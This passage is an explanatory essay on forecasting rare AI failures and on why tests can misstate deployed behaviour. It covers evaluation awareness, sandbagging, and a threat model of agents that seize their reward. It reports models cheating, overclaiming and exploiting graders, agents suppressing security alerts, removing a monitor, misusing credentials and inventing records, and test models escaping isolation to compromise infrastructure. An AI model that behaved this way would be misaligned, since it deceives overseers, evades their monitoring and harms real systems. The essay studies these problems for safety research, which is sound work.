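All these forecasts concern behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including one. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing one requires about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that answers a billion messages a day, a failure too rare for them to measure could still happen up to about 5,000 times a day.

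The grader's errors set another limit. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a sample large enough to contain one such failure will also contain about 100 false alarms, and a person would have to check every flagged reply.

Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, which testers of self-driving cars also use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from small samples. They start from the idea that a query can come close to causing a failure in a test without causing one. They call the chance that a reply to a query shows the behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Two queries may both get harmless replies even if p is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second.

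The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares and extend it to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

If the line is ln(1/n) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a, then the highest p to expect among n queries follows

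−ln p = C · n^(−k)

where C = e^(b/a) and k = −1/a. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same fraction.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 0.0001 and the single worst query has a p of 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows.

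| Queries | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 10 million | 11% |

The test may have produced no failures, yet the forecast is that at least one of ten million users will send a query that causes a failure in 11% of attempts.

Many queries that each rarely cause a failure can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 queries each get one reply, and each reply has a one in 100,000 chance of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

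Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely four Claude models were to answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. This takes little computation because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They then used small samples of queries to predict the highest probability in much larger ones.

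With 900 queries in the sample and 90,000 in the simulated deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

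A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues obtained similar results in two other tests. In the first, they counted any reply that contained a key term from the instructions, and they needed 100 to 500 replies per query to estimate p. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst of the larger set of queries would succeed more than half the time. In the second, they varied the instructions that a business might give its assistant and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to multiple-choice questions. A model's answers to such questions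 may not match what it would do as an agent.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, which fails if attackers learn from their attempts or users find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect this for many distributions but not all, and a small sample may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be visible. Because the fit uses only ten points, a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably.

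Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to work at larger scales too, but forecasting for ten million queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, about ten times further than they checked.

Extending the line also assumes that rare failures are extreme cases of the near-failures in the sample. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, which appears in one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would be the same whether or not the fault existed.

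## Agents that can tell a test from real use

A test of 1,000 queries is too small to reliably catch a phrase that appears in one query in a million. A test can also differ from real use in every run, for example because all the companies in it are invented. If an agent's behaviour depends on that difference, the result will be wrong however many runs the tester adds. The total variation distance between tests and real use limits the size of this error.

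### The worst case for a given distance

Let P(x) be the probability that a test puts the agent in situation x, and Q(x) the probability that real use does. A situation includes everything the agent has observed before it acts. If the agent behaves badly in situation x with probability b(x), then

real rate − test rate = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · b(x)

Since b(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest for a hypothetical agent that always behaves badly in situations that are more common in real use than in tests, and never does in the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance, δ. An agent's rate of bad behaviour can therefore differ by at most δ between tests and real use, and this agent's rate differs by exactly δ. The same limit holds for whole episodes in which an agent acts many times, but δ then also depends on the agent, because its actions affect what happens next.

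Suppose the customer has an example.com email address in 60% of a shop's test conversations and 10% of its real ones, and the conversations are otherwise alike. Then δ is 0.5. An agent that grants forbidden refunds unless it sees such an address will grant them in 40% of tests and 90% of real conversations, so the tester would still notice a problem. To pass every test, the agent would need a clue that appears in all of them.

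GPT-5.2 can find such clues in almost every traditional test. Williams and colleagues collected its runs on several kinds of test, including public maths and coding benchmarks and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They gave each complete run to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the run came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every category as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations.

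A detector's success puts a lower limit on δ, because δ is the largest difference in any event's probability between tests and real use, and "the detector flags this run" is an event. The probability of a flag differs by 98.9% − 5.4%, so δ is at least about 0.93. This makes the worst-case bound almost uninformative. Even if an agent had no failures in 3,000 of these tests, the upper limit on its real failure rate would still be above 93%.

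An agent could come close to this worst case by running the same check and behaving badly whenever a conversation seemed real. It would then behave badly in about 95% of real conversations and at most 1.1% of tests. A thousand tests might contain 11 failures, which the tester would notice. But if the agent misbehaved in only one in 100 of the conversations that seemed real, its failure rate in real use would be about 0.95%, and 1,000 tests would have at most about a 10% chance of containing any failures.

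Much of the distance may have little to do with testing itself. A competition maths problem differs from a request for a recipe whether or not anyone is testing the model. According to Williams and colleagues, the detector relied largely on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms seemed to involve users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Such clues usually appear at the start of a task, so the model being tested would see them before it acts.

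### Replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues ran the same check on replays, in which GPT-5.2 continued openings from its own real conversations. The detector flagged the replays at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, so between about 2% and 14%. This detector therefore gives a lower limit on δ of at most 0.09.

That is far better than 0.93, but it doesn't show that δ is small. Like the judge that compared real and simulated coding runs, the detector may have missed some differences.

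Another reason the two rates would be similar is that the false alarms came mainly from users' requests, which replays copy. The detector checked for signs of a test, but a model's behaviour can depend on any difference between a replay and real use, such as search results that are a month out of date.

Counting how often each conversation occurs wouldn't give an upper limit either. Long conversations almost never repeat, so two samples of real conversations would share almost none, and comparing them directly would give a distance close to 1.

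The detector is also too crude for rare behaviour. A distance of about 0.0003 is enough for an error as large as the one in OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, and a detector that flags 5% of real conversations can't reveal a distance that small.

### How often models mention being tested

The detector measures whether GPT-5.2 can tell a test from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues also used monitors to check how often GPT-5.2 raised the subject unasked in its reasoning as it worked. The monitors looked for explicit statements that it was being tested, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how somebody will check or grade the work. The middle column covers only alignment tests.

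| GPT-5.2's written reasoning | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| States that this is a test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 can identify nearly all these tests when asked, but it explicitly identifies them as tests in at most about a quarter of its runs. A tester who counts only explicit statements will underestimate how often the model could behave differently in tests than in real use. The monitors also judged that reasoning about whether it was being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays.

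Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts to classify as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. Both models and people did worse on ordinary chats, where the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and people scored 0.81. All the models guessed "test" too often.

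Training can increase evaluation awareness. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compares early and late versions of a model from one long reinforcement learning run, and the rate rises from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the alignment training given to OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its rate.

A fall in how often a model's output mentions being tested is hard to interpret. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and write about them less often.

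Anthropic tries to get around this problem by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test is linked to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

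cheema's main objection is that Anthropic reports neither how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour nor in which direction. Without the direction, a reader can't tell whether the real rate of misbehaviour is likely to be higher or lower than the test rate.

### Six models that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models at OpenAI behaved worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually worry about. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. They defined the *eval-production behavior gap* as the difference between a model's success rate in the test and its success rate in real situations that called for a comparable decision.

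Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports results for six models on a test of whether agents heed warnings and on real cases from anonymised Codex records. All six did worse in the test than in the real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

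Success was closely linked to what the model thought the test was about. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which it correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings. When it guessed that it was supposed to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, the success rate was 22.8%. The rate over all runs was 46.1%. This makes sense if, for example, an agent clearing out a folder finds a note asking it not to delete a certain file. The agent should ignore the note if an attacker planted it, but not if a colleague left it as a warning.

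These figures alone don't establish that the guess caused the failure. A clearly worded warning could make it easier both to guess the purpose of the test and to do the right thing. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models:

- Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.
- Telling it the correct objective, or an incorrect one, shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

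The experiment is good evidence that a belief about the objective can change behaviour, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap such beliefs explain. Telling a model that the test is about heeding warnings comes close to telling it to heed them, so this may have a larger effect than a guess the model makes on its own. The difference of 38.5 points between right and wrong guesses could account for the largest gap only if the model guessed wrong almost every time. Hsu and Arnesen do report that the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective.

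According to Infobae, the researchers caution that the match between test cases and real ones is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The first caveat is more serious, because people who write tests to provoke failures tend to choose difficult cases. The models might therefore have done worse on the test cases than on the real ones even if they had not recognised the test.

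The gap also varied between models by up to 27 points, so a developer can't correct test scores by adding the same amount to each. For example, a model that scored 50% with a 10-point gap would succeed in 60% of real cases, while one that scored 40% with a 37-point gap would succeed in 77%. But OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped somewhat to compare them.

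### Evidence in both directions

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

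This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that a bare statement about being evaluated has no significant effect. But peralice's line also contains a hint about what the benchmark measures, so the result may be another case of a model responding to the objective. The result comes from a single task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative.

On a larger set of planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next most honest model, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have an exploitable flaw. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, the tests with planted opportunities make it look safer than it is.

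Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that behaves worse when it expects a grade. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. The model hacked and cheated on graded tasks, but when ordinary users asked for help with terrorist plots, it refused, as the normal version did. It helped with them when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

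Qi and colleagues built this model to misbehave, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. But it suggests one reason a test can overstate misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for exploiting graders, it may learn to do so only when a grader seems to be present. A tester therefore can't treat a model's test result as a best or worst case without knowing how that model responds to signs of a test.

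### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on tests alone

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe. It also says that the methods for measuring how well models recognise tests are imperfect.

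The report's other concern is *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly in a test. A model that appears unable to help with a dangerous task might have held back to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. It might also have done badly for a harmless reason, such as reluctance to act dishonestly when the test called for it. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from a real lack of ability by the low score alone.

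Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, for example by basing them on transcripts of real work inside the company and giving them realistic infrastructure. It also intends to keep arguments for safety that would still hold even if models could recognise the tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment.

Monitoring avoids the distance δ because it observes real use, but OpenAI points out that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures can take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Models can also interfere with monitors. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) reports two cases at OpenAI in October 2026. In the first, a coding agent that had been told not to send Slack messages applied the instruction to automated security alerts and directed another agent to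 suppress them. Three days later, an agent working for a second coding agent removed a monitor during a software migration.

OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, giving them a lot of computing power to vary a task and its surroundings until the tested model misbehaves. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user. An audit can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur in real use. A model that recognises the audit can also still behave well throughout.

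Tests can still be useful if they are based on what went wrong in practice. OpenAI built such tests from the failures of its model for long tasks, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use.

### Agents that no test could clear

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) argues that better tests would not be enough for some future agents. It concerns *long-term planning agents*, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. The main example is agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise their reward over long periods.

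The argument starts from the claim that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because it would get more reward by controlling the reward itself than by serving them. The agent must also be able to act on that incentive when it gets the chance. Tests would miss the danger only if the agent could recognise when an attempt would fail and behaved well in those cases.

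Suppose an agent expects to earn a reward of 0.8 per step for the next 10,000 steps by doing what its operators want, or 8,000 in total. If it seized control of its reward, it would earn 1 per step, or 10,000, but if it tried and failed, it would earn nothing. Trying has a higher expected reward only if the chance of success is above 80%. In a sealed test that chance is zero, so an agent that recognises the test does what its operators want every time the test is repeated. Unlike the counting agent, which passes every T-step test and misbehaves at a fixed step, this agent waits until an attempt is likely enough to succeed.

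When tests are hard to recognise, the agent's decision also depends on t, its estimate of the chance that it is being tested. If an attempt would succeed 90% of the time in real use, it is worth 9,000 × (1 − t), which exceeds 8,000 only if t is below about 11%. Realistic tests could therefore deter such an agent as long as it remained unsure. But its good behaviour would not establish that it was safe, because it would make the attempt once it was confident that the opportunity was real.

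Cohen and colleagues claim that testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies, and conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and the article's abstract lists mandatory reporting as another measure. These proposals are much stricter than the rules for automated cars, which let a manufacturer build the system first and then present evidence that it is safe.

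The argument may not apply to today's language models, since it is unclear whether they pursue reward over long periods in this way. The six models in OpenAI's study don't closely resemble a hidden schemer, because they often wrote that they were being tested and did worse in the test than in real use. But these results don't refute the argument, which is about more capable agents. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, which is closer to what the argument predicts.

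It is also unclear how a regulator would decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". An agent that can hide its intentions in a test might also hide its abilities. Controls on resources avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to test the finished agent, but they could restrict harmless systems that need the same resources.

Developers can also use readings of a model's internal activity, which could reveal a plan that its behaviour conceals. Anthropic already uses such readings to look for test awareness that a model doesn't put into words. This evidence would be strong if the readings were reliable, but to establish that, researchers would need models known to be hiding something. Even then, a method that works on models trained to hide things might fail on one that learned to do so by itself.

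Developers could also train models to behave the same way whether or not they believe they are being tested. cheema calls this *evaluation invariance* and quotes the guidelines in which Anthropic asks Claude for it. For an invariant model, the distance δ would matter much less, because the clues that reveal a test would not affect what the model does. But checking for invariance by changing the clues in a test still relies on a test, and a capable planning agent could behave consistently across all the versions it recognised as tests.

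### Tests that reached real systems

The example of the planning agent assumed a sealed test, in which bad behaviour does no harm. In July 2026 that assumption proved false for OpenAI. According to IT-Online, models in cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's disclosure describes the models as intensely focused on solving the test, but doesn't conclude that they recognised it as a test. In OpenAI's later analysis, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests was more than 100 times lower with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, which the original tests had left out. So although the original tests did real damage, they greatly overstated how often ChatGPT would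 behave this way.
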